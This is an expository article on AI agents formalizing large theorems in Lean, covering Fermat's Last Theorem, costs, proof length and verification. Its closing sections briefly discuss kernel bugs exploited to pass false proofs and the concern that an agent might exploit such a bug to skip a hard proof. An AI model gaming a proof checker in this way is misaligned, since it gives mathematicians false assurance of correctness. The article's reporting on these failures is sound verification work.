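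The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In outline:

1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. From these numbers one can build a Frey curve, which is a kind of elliptic curve (a curve given by a cubic equation).
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur's shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the curve, its mod p representation, does not break into smaller pieces.
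3. Wiles's argument, which starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, shows that the curve comes from a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that there is a modular form of a particularly simple type. No such form exists, so the numbers a, b and c don't exist either.

Each of the theorems named here rests on a large theory, and Mathlib lacked much of it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began in the early hours of 7 August, and the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the next day. They passed 10,000 on the sixth day. The final version has 29,511 theorems, supported by about 533,000 small lemmas. About 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are software-generated boilerplate.

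The agents reduced the work by proving Mazur's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs, much as the Flyspeck team had stated its lemmas narrowly. They also started from human work, using Mathlib and adapting 106 files from Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London and from an earlier formalization that covers "regular" prime exponents. Buzzard points out in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that the new argument works only for exponents of 17 and above, and that the earlier formalization covers the smaller ones.

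The agents were poor at predicting how long their own work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. At noon on the tenth day, one agent received a step marked "weeks" and finished it in 2 hours and 16 minutes, with a 7,300-line proof. It explained that an earlier proof of its own already contained the hard part. The estimates presumably reflect how long people take, since nearly everything written about formalization before 2026 describes human projects.

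### What Prove2Me changed

The first attempts failed. Agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from these attempts. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed for formalizing mathematics.

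Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. It works like a blueprint, except that the agents wrote and revised the plan themselves. Any agent can split a hard theorem into lemmas and leave them for others, and an agent looking for work searches the graph for open statements that are ready.

The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files. To check a proof, Lean needs only the statements that the proof relies on, so changing one proof doesn't force everything that depends on it to compile again. Each statement has a description in ordinary English, which lets agents search for results they can reuse. The search missed some reusable results, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of declarations elsewhere in the project.

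A false statement in the graph could waste the work of every agent that relied on it, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. A second reviewer had computed a case that the first agent had only argued about, and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

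Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so its "proved" label did not guarantee that the whole proof was correct. Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a 96-core machine. The comparator tool and an independent kernel called nanoda also accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the files and ran comparator himself. He found that the files take nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

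During the run, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and a person made at least one comment about which of Mazur's arguments the agents had used. The more important human work came before the run, when Peng's group built the platform and Anthropic worked out why the first attempts had failed.

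DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, concludes that the environment in which agents work matters as much as the model. The failed attempts suggest that agents need some way to coordinate, though a second run showed that they don't need Prove2Me to do it.

### The repeat in November

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and worked without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. One agent led the other 999. Instead of the graph, they shared a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes, and a store of Lean files. The only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead agent of how much time remained.

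The team used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as in August, and wrote a proof of roughly 1.9 million lines, a seventh as long. The work took 28.7 hours, compared with eleven days in August, which makes it about nine times as fast. Using fewer tokens explains part of the speedup. The rest came from running more agents at once, which produced tokens about three times as fast, at 70 million an hour compared with 23 million in August.

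The second team had a considerable head start, however. Anthropic gave it the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, along with a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the definitions used in the statements, and 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved. The August agents had to work out suitable definitions and intermediate statements themselves, and Gonthier's team had found that kind of work the slowest part of the odd-order project. The two-thirds saving therefore reflects both a better model and an easier task, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

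Adding agents also required more equipment. On a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the 1,000-agent run, each agent got its own virtual machine.

### What the tokens would have cost

Anthropic ran its own model, so nobody paid a bill for either proof. A comparable model's list price gives a rough idea of what an outside customer would have paid. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens and Fable 5.2 at $40.

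August: 6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000

November: 2,000 million tokens × $40 per million = $80,000

The August figure works out to about $10 per theorem the agents proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* makes the same calculation and calls the result an illustration rather than a cost.

Both sums leave out the text that the agents read, which was the larger expense in the combinatorics project. The agents there read about 148 tokens for every token they wrote, mostly the same text over and over. Rereading has become cheaper since then. The Free Press Journal reports that Fable 5.1 charges $0.25 per million tokens for text it has recently processed, a fortieth of its normal input price of $10. If the Fermat agents read as much as the combinatorics agents, and reused stored text as efficiently as Gloeckle and colleagues assumed, then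 the 148 tokens would cost as much as about 20 tokens at the full input price. That adds $200 for every million tokens written:

August: 6,000 × ($50 + $200) = $1.5 million

November: 2,000 × ($40 + $160) = $400,000

These totals could be much too high or much too low. The combinatorics agents used a different model and different software, and a model that reasons at length before acting produces more output tokens per input token. So $300,000 is a minimum at list prices, and $1.5 million is a guess at the full cost of tokens.

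Even the higher figure leaves out the failed attempts before the August run, unless Anthropic counted them in its six billion. It also excludes salaries, the development of Prove2Me and the computers that ran Lean. Maintaining the proof takes further work. When Anthropic moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair.

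Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his own grant of about £1 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the two estimates for August are about a quarter of his grant and slightly more than all of it. However, the two projects differ in scope. The Claude agents went all the way to the axioms, further than Buzzard had promised to go, but his grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's run produced neither.

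### Four other large results

The table puts both Fermat runs beside the other results. A dash means that the accounts used here give no figure.

| Result | Length of informal proof | Time | Lines of Lean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to an Erdős conjecture (June) | Includes a theorem with a proof of over 100 pages | 3 weeks | 1.2 million | – |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (August) | Thousands of pages, with prerequisites | 11 days | 13 million | $300,000 at list prices, output only |
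| Navier–Stokes (September) | 166 pages | 17 hours | – | – |
| Poincaré conjecture (September) | Over 500 pages | About half a month | 3.2 million | Under $30,000 |
| Classification of finite simple groups (October) | About 15,000 pages | 24 days | – | – |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeat (November) | As above, with a head start | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | $80,000 at list prices, output only |

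The Erdős case shows how much of the work of formalizing a paper can come from a single theorem it cites. Buzzard tells the story in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In May 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT produced a paper with a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős's. Buzzard asked whether anyone had formalized it, and within a week the company Logical Intelligence had translated the entire paper. But the paper relied on a deep theorem of number theory, and the company had proved only that this theorem implies the counterexample. Proving the theorem itself requires large parts of global class field theory, and in 2025 Buzzard had thought that formalizing them was a fantasy. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then guided OpenAI's model Sol in formalizing the rest, which took three weeks and 1.2 million lines.

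AI can formalize a new result within hours when Mathlib already contains the background. In July, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample, found by Sol, to a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a formal version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file, written by Claude Fable, whose statement used only concepts already in Mathlib. He checked it in less than five minutes.

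The Poincaré conjecture is the only one of these large results with a published cost in money. The conjecture is that any closed three-dimensional shape on which every loop can shrink to a point is topologically a sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003 in three terse papers totalling fewer than 70 pages, which John Morgan and Gang Tian later expanded into a book of more than 500. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a formalization based on that book by a group at Peking University. Three AI developers with mathematical backgrounds ran the agents, and several mathematicians volunteered. The group completed the main body in half a month and spent less than $30,000 on language models and servers, or under $60 per page of the book.

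That is surprisingly cheap next to the Fermat run, where the Claude agents wrote about 460 output tokens for each line of the final proof. At that rate, 3.2 million lines would need 1.5 billion output tokens, which would cost about $74,000 at Fable 5.1's price, not counting input. So FrenzyMath must have used fewer tokens per line or paid less for each token, through cheaper models or subscriptions. The group used only models that anyone can buy. Four other people released an independent formalization of the same theorem on the same day.

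The largest of these proofs is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, formalized it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Formalizing the proof's 15,000 pages would have taken 330 to 1,000 person-years at the old rates for textbooks and Flyspeck, which were one to three working weeks a page.

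Smaller theorems may need no special budget. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes). They used Prove2Me and finished in three days.

### Did the cost fall by four orders of magnitude?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It released a Lean proof with the paper. Cook used this case to estimate how far the cost of formalization had fallen. He took his figure of 132,800 person-hours for the 166-page paper, which counts each page as 20 textbook pages, and divided it by the 17 hours that OpenAI needed:

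132,800 ÷ 17 ≈ 7,800

Cook rounds this to four orders of magnitude and calls it a revolutionary drop in cost. He assumes the factor of 20, arguing that research papers are denser than textbooks and can cite anything already published. Both points are true, but they don't establish a particular number. Without the factor, the ratio is about 390. At Flyspeck's rate of three weeks a page, the job would take about 20,000 person-hours, and the ratio would be about 1,200.

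A bigger problem is that Cook divides labour by elapsed time. Person-hours add up the hours of everyone involved, while the 17 hours are how long the work lasted, however many agents took part. If OpenAI had used 1,000 agents, as Anthropic did in November, the agents would have worked 17,000 hours in total, nearly as many as people would need at Flyspeck's rate. An hour of an agent's time costs much less than an hour of an expert's, but an estimate of cost has to establish how much less.

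At $50 an hour, 132,800 hours of labour cost $6.6 million. If the cost fell by Cook's factor of 7,800, OpenAI's Lean proof cost $850, which is 17 hours at $50. This values the time of OpenAI's entire system at one employee's wage. At Fable 5.2's list price, $850 would cover about 18 minutes of the November Fermat team's output.

The next table compares costs in dollars, with human labour priced at $50 an hour and one to three working weeks allowed for each page. The Poincaré figure is FrenzyMath's $30,000 plus $13,000 for the three developers' labour, assuming they worked full time for half a month. The Fermat figures are based on the August estimates above, with Buzzard's "thousands of pages" counted as 2,000. The machine's cost for Navier–Stokes has to be estimated from other projects, and ranges from the Poincaré rate of $60 a page to the roughly $1,400 a page that AutoformBot needed for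 its most expensive textbook.

| Proof | Cost with human labour | Cost with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | $1–3 million | About $43,000 | 23–70 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | $4–12 million | $0.3–1.5 million | 3–40 |
| Navier–Stokes | $0.3–1 million | $10,000–234,000 | 1.4–100 |

The Poincaré row deserves the most weight because most of its AI cost is reported spending. Judging by that row, the cost of a large formalization seems to have fallen by a factor of 20 to 70. The factor would be lower if the volunteers put in many hours or the developers spent months preparing their software. It would be higher if a person needed more than three weeks a page, which is quite possible for a proof whose prerequisites nobody had formalized. Even at 16 weeks a page, the upper limit from the odd-order project, the factor would be only about 370.

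Cook's figure better reflects the waiting time. Twenty people sharing 20,000 hours of work perfectly would need about half a year to formalize the Navier–Stokes proof, and few projects could find 20 suitable experts or divide the work so well. OpenAI took 17 hours, which is roughly 250 times faster. For short proofs, the money saved may also be larger than in the table. Cook now uses AI to write formal proofs that check his blog posts, which he would never have done if it had cost a week's salary. A proof on the scale of Poincaré is still expensive, and FrenzyMath describes its cost as affordable for some academic institutions but not yet for everyone.

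## Are machine-written formal proofs longer, and does length still indicate cost?

AI has made formal proofs much cheaper to produce, but machine-written proofs are usually longer than those in Mathlib. A few projects are enormous for the mathematics they contain. Machine-written proofs are much closer in length to what people write to formalize a single research result.

### Comparing similar proofs

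The best test is to compare human and machine proofs of the same theorem, but few such pairs exist because people mostly use AI on theorems that nobody has formalized yet. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) reports that more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean, from 2021, were shorter than Mathlib's proofs of the same theorems.

Urysohn's metrization theorem gives conditions under which a topological space's structure comes from a notion of distance. The agent run by Urban needed 2,174 lines to prove it in Megalodon, not counting the 112 earlier definitions and theorems the proof cites. Bryant and colleagues report that Lawrence Paulson had Claude Opus 4.6 prove it in Isabelle, following the same textbook, in 275 lines and about two and a half hours. AI wrote both proofs, so the eightfold gap probably comes mostly from Isabelle's larger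 library and better automation.

The sphere-packing project mixes human and machine work. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had written about 20,000 lines when Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., finished the proof in five days and brought the total to 80,000. Nobody knows how many lines people would have needed for the rest. For the related theorem in 24 dimensions, Gauss had only the paper to work from, and Scientific American reports that it produced around 120,000 lines. Gloeckle and colleagues put the research articles behind the two results at 40 pages in total, which makes about 5,000 lines a page. Their own formalization of a combinatorics textbook took 260 lines a page, and Flyspeck, which people wrote, took about 1,700.

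In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compared four AI-generated Lean libraries with Mathlib and two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution. They counted intermediate claims, which are facts stated and proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can cite them. They also counted private declarations, which other files can't use.

| Library | Written by | Intermediate claims per theorem | Share of text in items used exactly once | Private declarations |
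|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1% |
| CSLib (computer science) | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4% |
| PhysLib (physics) | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 19% |
| ATLAS | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37% |

The median proof has 10 to 17 names and symbols in the human-written libraries and 22 to 49 in the AI-generated ones. The median is 12 in the human-written CSLib and 34 in the AI-generated CSLib Frontier, which covers the same subject.

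Some of this gap reflects what the code is for. Mathlib's community also writes and reviews an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library. These average 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. Aryal found something similar in complete proofs, the kind the kernel checks. He compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and counted the steps per theorem. The median was 27 for OpenAI's projects, 29 for human research projects and 18.5 for Mathlib. The human sample is small, with 11 projects from two efforts, but it suggests that people who want one particular theorem don't write compactly either.

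### Where the extra lines come from

Duplication is the most obvious cause. According to Claude's own assessment of the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. More than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. Generated preambles take up 31% of the bytes. They switch off some of Lean's automatic features so that proofs keep working when the material around them changes.

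Agents also prove special cases of theorems that the library already has in general form. Hariharan and colleagues found that the agent Gauss had proved formulas for the Fourier transforms of particular Gaussian functions, which follow from a result in Mathlib, and facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. When the library lacks the general theorem, as with several of the deep results behind Fermat's Last Theorem, proving only a special case can save lines, but a later project that needs another case will have to prove it separately.

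Abandoned detours can stay in the code too. In Urban's project, the failed first approach to the Tietze extension theorem produced about 6,000 lines that were no use for the final proof, which is 10,369 lines long. In the combinatorics project, agents began to develop the theory behind a formula for counting domino tilings, which the book mentions without proving.

A less visible cause is the habit of naming steps that don't need a name. Suppose a fact has a proof of p steps and the author uses it u times. Writing the proof out each time takes up steps. Proving it once takes p steps, plus one for the name and one for each use. So naming the fact shortens the proof only if

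up > p + u + 1.

A fact used once never meets this condition, because p is never greater than p + 2. Aryal found that 82% of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs are used exactly once. The share in Mathlib is not much lower, at 74%, but OpenAI's proofs contain over three times as many claims per hundred steps. As a result, 40% of them would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in the human research projects. (Such claims may still help a reader follow the argument.)

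Nobody requires the agents to write short proofs, whereas Mathlib's reviewers have contributors shorten and reorganize theirs before accepting them. To protect finished work, Urban instructed the agent to compare the size of each backup with the last one and justify any decrease, but this also discouraged tidying. Reading accounts for much of the cost of running an agent, so proving a small fact again may be cheaper than searching a library for it.

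### What cleanup removes

Cleanup can make proofs much shorter. *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), by Math, Inc., reports that Gauss cut its own code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. For the eight-dimensional case alone, Hariharan and colleagues report a drop from 80,000 lines to 60,000. According to Aryal, a tool called ProofOptimizer more than halves the length of proofs of competition problems. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) rates its agent's proofs as generally of high quality, but reports several inductions that spelled out every case and could have been written on one line.

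Rearranging the steps within each proof would save much less. Aryal calculated how short each complete proof could be if its author named exactly the repeated pieces worth naming. His averages imply savings of about 10% for OpenAI's proofs, 20% for the sphere-packing code and 2% for Mathlib. These figures cover only exact repetition within a single complete proof, not within its script. The larger savings presumably come from merging duplicates across files, using stronger tactics and deleting unused material.

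Deleting unused material can remove results that are useful elsewhere. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Chris Birkbeck, a leader of the sphere-packing project, pointed out that the shortened code no longer contained a result about modular forms. The main theorem didn't need it, but he eventually wanted it in Mathlib, and Math, Inc. put it back.

### How many lines per page did Fermat take?

Dividing the 13 million lines of the August proof by the 129 pages of Wiles's proof gives about 100,000 lines a page. This number is nearly meaningless, because the code also proves results that those pages only cite. The table uses larger page counts. Anthropic's reference list includes seven older articles, by Mazur, Ribet and others, which total 341 pages. The last two rows are guesses at what Kevin Buzzard's "thousands of pages" might mean. The final column uses the 1.9 million lines that Anthropic's agents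 wrote in November.

| Informal text | Pages | Lines per page, August | Lines per page, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles's proof, including a companion paper with Taylor | 129 | 101,000 | 15,000 |
| The same plus the seven articles | 470 | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| All prerequisites, low guess | 2,000 | 6,500 | 950 |
| All prerequisites, higher guess | 5,000 | 2,600 | 380 |

At 35 lines of text per page, the last two rows give de Bruijn factors of about 190 and 74 for August, and 27 and 11 for November. Human-written proofs measured in lines mostly have factors between 8 and 25. So the August proof is bloated even at the lower factor, while the November proof may be no longer than a human-written one. The November agents' head start could explain part of the difference.

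A fair factor would divide by an informal text containing exactly the mathematics in the code. That text would include Wiles's argument and every cited proof the agents followed, but only the cases they proved and nothing they took from Mathlib. Nobody has written it, and the total page count of the cited works is a poor substitute. For example, mathematicians usually cite a 1978 paper by Mazur for one step about the Frey curve, but an agent that reviewed the finished statements found that the proof had followed an argument from his 1977 paper. To find the right denominator, someone would have to trace 29,511 theorems back to the passages they formalize, or write out the missing proofs.

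### Applying the old rule for labour

The old rate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte doesn't need an informal text, only the size of the code. Anthropic gives the length in lines, so the calculation has to assume a number of bytes per line. Urban's topology file has 7,807,911 bytes in 169,122 lines, or 46 bytes a line. If the Fermat code is similar:

13 million lines × 46 bytes ≈ 600 MB

600 MB × 2.5 person-years per MB ≈ 1,500 person-years

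To do that much work in 11 days, Anthropic would have needed about 50,000 people. For the November proof of the same theorem, the rule gives only about 220 person-years. The rule also overestimates how long the job would have taken people, because they would never have written 13 million lines. At one to three working weeks a page, 2,000 pages would take them 44 to 133 person-years.

For sphere packing, the rule can be checked against the human team's own estimate. Gauss added 60,000 lines to the eight-dimensional proof, which the rule converts to about 7 person-years. According to Math, Inc., the team expected to need six more months, which would have been 3 person-years even if all six of its leaders had worked full time.

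Cleanup makes the rule's estimate less accurate, because it shortens the proof while adding to the total work. In this project, cleanup cut the proof from 80,000 lines to 60,000, which lowered the estimate for Gauss's part from 7 person-years to under 5. Hariharan and colleagues say that this cleanup was harder than generating the proof.

Length doesn't predict computing cost well either. For each line of the final Fermat proof, the November agents generated more than twice as many tokens as the August agents. Among the textbook projects, the list price per line varied about sixtyfold.

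### What length still measures

A proof's length still affects everyone who uses it later. More code takes more storage and usually more time to check, though length predicts checking time only roughly. Per line, the August Fermat proof takes three or four times as long to compile as Mathlib. About 11,700 of its files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, some of them 2,000 times the default, while Mathlib has five such settings.

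A high factor means readers have more text to get through for each idea. More than 900 of the Fermat files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with only two of Mathlib's own files. If the factor is high because authors kept proving the same facts privately instead of sharing them, the proof may also be hard to reuse. Line counts alone can't establish such duplication, and counts like Asher and Pellegrino's are more informative. These burdens recur whenever someone reads, checks or builds on the proof, whereas the work of generating it is done once.

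## What work is left for people once a machine has written the proof?

When a company announces that Lean has checked its proof, someone still has to find out exactly what Lean checked. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask. The table shows how much work it takes to answer each one in a hard case.

| Question | What a person has to do | Cost in a hard case |
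|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | Read the statement and every definition it uses that is not in Mathlib | Finite simple groups: 5,600 lines, or 93 hours at a minute a line |
| Does the code compile? | Isolate the code and build it | Fermat: almost 6 hours on a 96-core machine |
| Does the proof use only the standard axioms? | Run one command and read a short list | Very little, once the code has compiled |
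| Does a second kernel accept it? | Export the proof and run another checker | Fermat: 15 hours for the full comparator check |

If reading takes a minute a line, which is only an assumption, it would probably cost more than the machine time. At $50 an hour, reading the definitions for the finite simple groups would cost about $4,700. If a large enough computer rents for $10 an hour, the 21 hours of machine time for Fermat's Last Theorem would cost $210.

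### Reading the statement

Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement means the same as the informal theorem. Buzzard illustrates the problem with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts any well-formed statement and only rejects bad proofs.

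Anyone who knows both Lean and some mathematics would spot this quickly, and an AI system asked to refute the statement would find the counterexample too. A true statement that is weaker than the intended theorem is harder to catch. Any attempt to refute it will fail, so someone has to compare it with the original.

How long it takes to check a formal statement depends mostly on whether Mathlib already has the definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A specialist can check the statement in minutes without reading the proof.

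At the other extreme, a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in algebraic geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks several of the concepts involved. At a minute a line, reading that code to check the statement would take more than four working weeks.

The classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. The file with the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from the AI-generated library Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Many of them describe the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit into none of the infinite families. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

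That is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If the definition of a sporadic group accidentally described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and Lean would accept no proof of it. But a definition that was too loose and let in extra groups would only make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a person still needs to check for definitions like that.

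Mistakes of this sort also occur in small projects. *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's four questions to 26 Lean files from Artificial Wasteland, the website that published it. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI formalize 18 of the 68 open problems in one of its benchmarks. The statements are fairly simple and passed the group's own review, but the group was still looking for Lean experts to check them.

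### Compiling the code and listing the axioms

Buzzard's first attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory. He had put the code in an isolated sandbox because AI-generated code could in principle delete his files. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, so an independent check of a proof this large may depend on help from the company whose work is under review.

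Asher reports that checking the proof with the comparator tool took another 15 hours on one core and up to 300 gigabytes of memory. Technical problems also took up people's time. Some early users, he adds, could not build the proof even on large cloud machines until they raised a limit in the operating system.

After a successful build, one Lean command lists the axioms a proof depends on. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard ones. Comparator's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, shows a configuration that permits only those three and makes a second kernel optional.

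Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why the list matters. The security company found that the compiled code for one of Lean's text functions did not match the function's logical definition. Its researchers combined the two conflicting answers to derive a contradiction, then used it to write a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that looked valid on the screen. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used a feature that makes Lean trust the result of compiled code. That feature adds an extra axiom, which the command listed. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report.

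A new axiom in a theorem's list of axioms doesn't always mean something is wrong. Artificial Wasteland found that one unchanged theorem used two of Lean's three standard axioms under version 4.35 and all three under 4.36, because the newer version produced a different proof of a routine fact. Anyone who publishes a list of axioms therefore also needs to record the Lean version.

### Can the kernel be wrong?

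In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof of something false. The proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar, exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a minimal example. He stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic.

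The false proof also passed a second kernel, nanoda. Kumar had used a version that was a week out of date and contained an unrelated bug that had since been fixed. He thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the bug. So using two independent kernels is a good defence only if both are up to date.

Lawrence Paulson was more pessimistic in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on his blog Machine Logic on 30 July 2026. He knew of no independent checker that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel, and he compared storing complete proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI employee, using an AI system specialized in security, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which Nanoda caught. This is better support for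 independent checkers than Paulson had seen, although it comes from a deliberate search for bugs rather than from a proof submitted in good faith.

Lean's logic is less of a worry than its code. Earlier work had shown that the logic is consistent if ordinary set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further and show that exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers can be proved in both systems.

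Developers have started to prove that the checkers are correct, to rule out programming mistakes in them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so some circularity remains. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

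For an ordinary project, getting this extra assurance now takes almost no time or effort. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and one command runs every kernel that comes with Lean. But De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, and he mentions one repository with more than 50 million lines.

AI made this work more urgent. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's kernel had very few serious bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them. People also worried that an agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof, though Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this unprompted. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used tools including con-leche to check it.

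### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. These checks have fallen behind the proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it is providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add others later. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

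Counts of the formalized results vary. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. In November, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325. The same post also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, and he doesn't explain how the two figures relate. They may differ because several papers can cover the same theorem, since there are nearly twice as many papers as problems, but this is a guess.

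For around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered every paper's main result. Buzzard's impression is that the company published whatever formalizations it had at the time, including unfinished ones.

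The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. That is weak evidence that formalization works, because more than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code either, and a single error caused all three withdrawals. A better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalized papers is that Lean would not have accepted a proof with a wrong sign in a step that mattered.

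By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They estimate, very roughly, that the computation for an average result would cost $100 to $1,000. Checking a formal statement could cost less. If a specialist needed an hour for each of the 290 theorems, the job would take about seven working weeks and cost $14,500, or $50 per theorem. But the theorems come from many branches of mathematics, so the checking would need dozens of specialists who also read Lean. Buzzard wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet applied his tests systematically, though he had no reason to think the results would fail them.

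### The written proof and the people behind it

A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. An AI system that gets stuck while translating a written argument can try a different argument, and Lean will accept any valid proof of the formal statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right. But the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the steps in the paper are valid, which matters to anyone who wants to learn the argument from the paper or adapt one of its steps.

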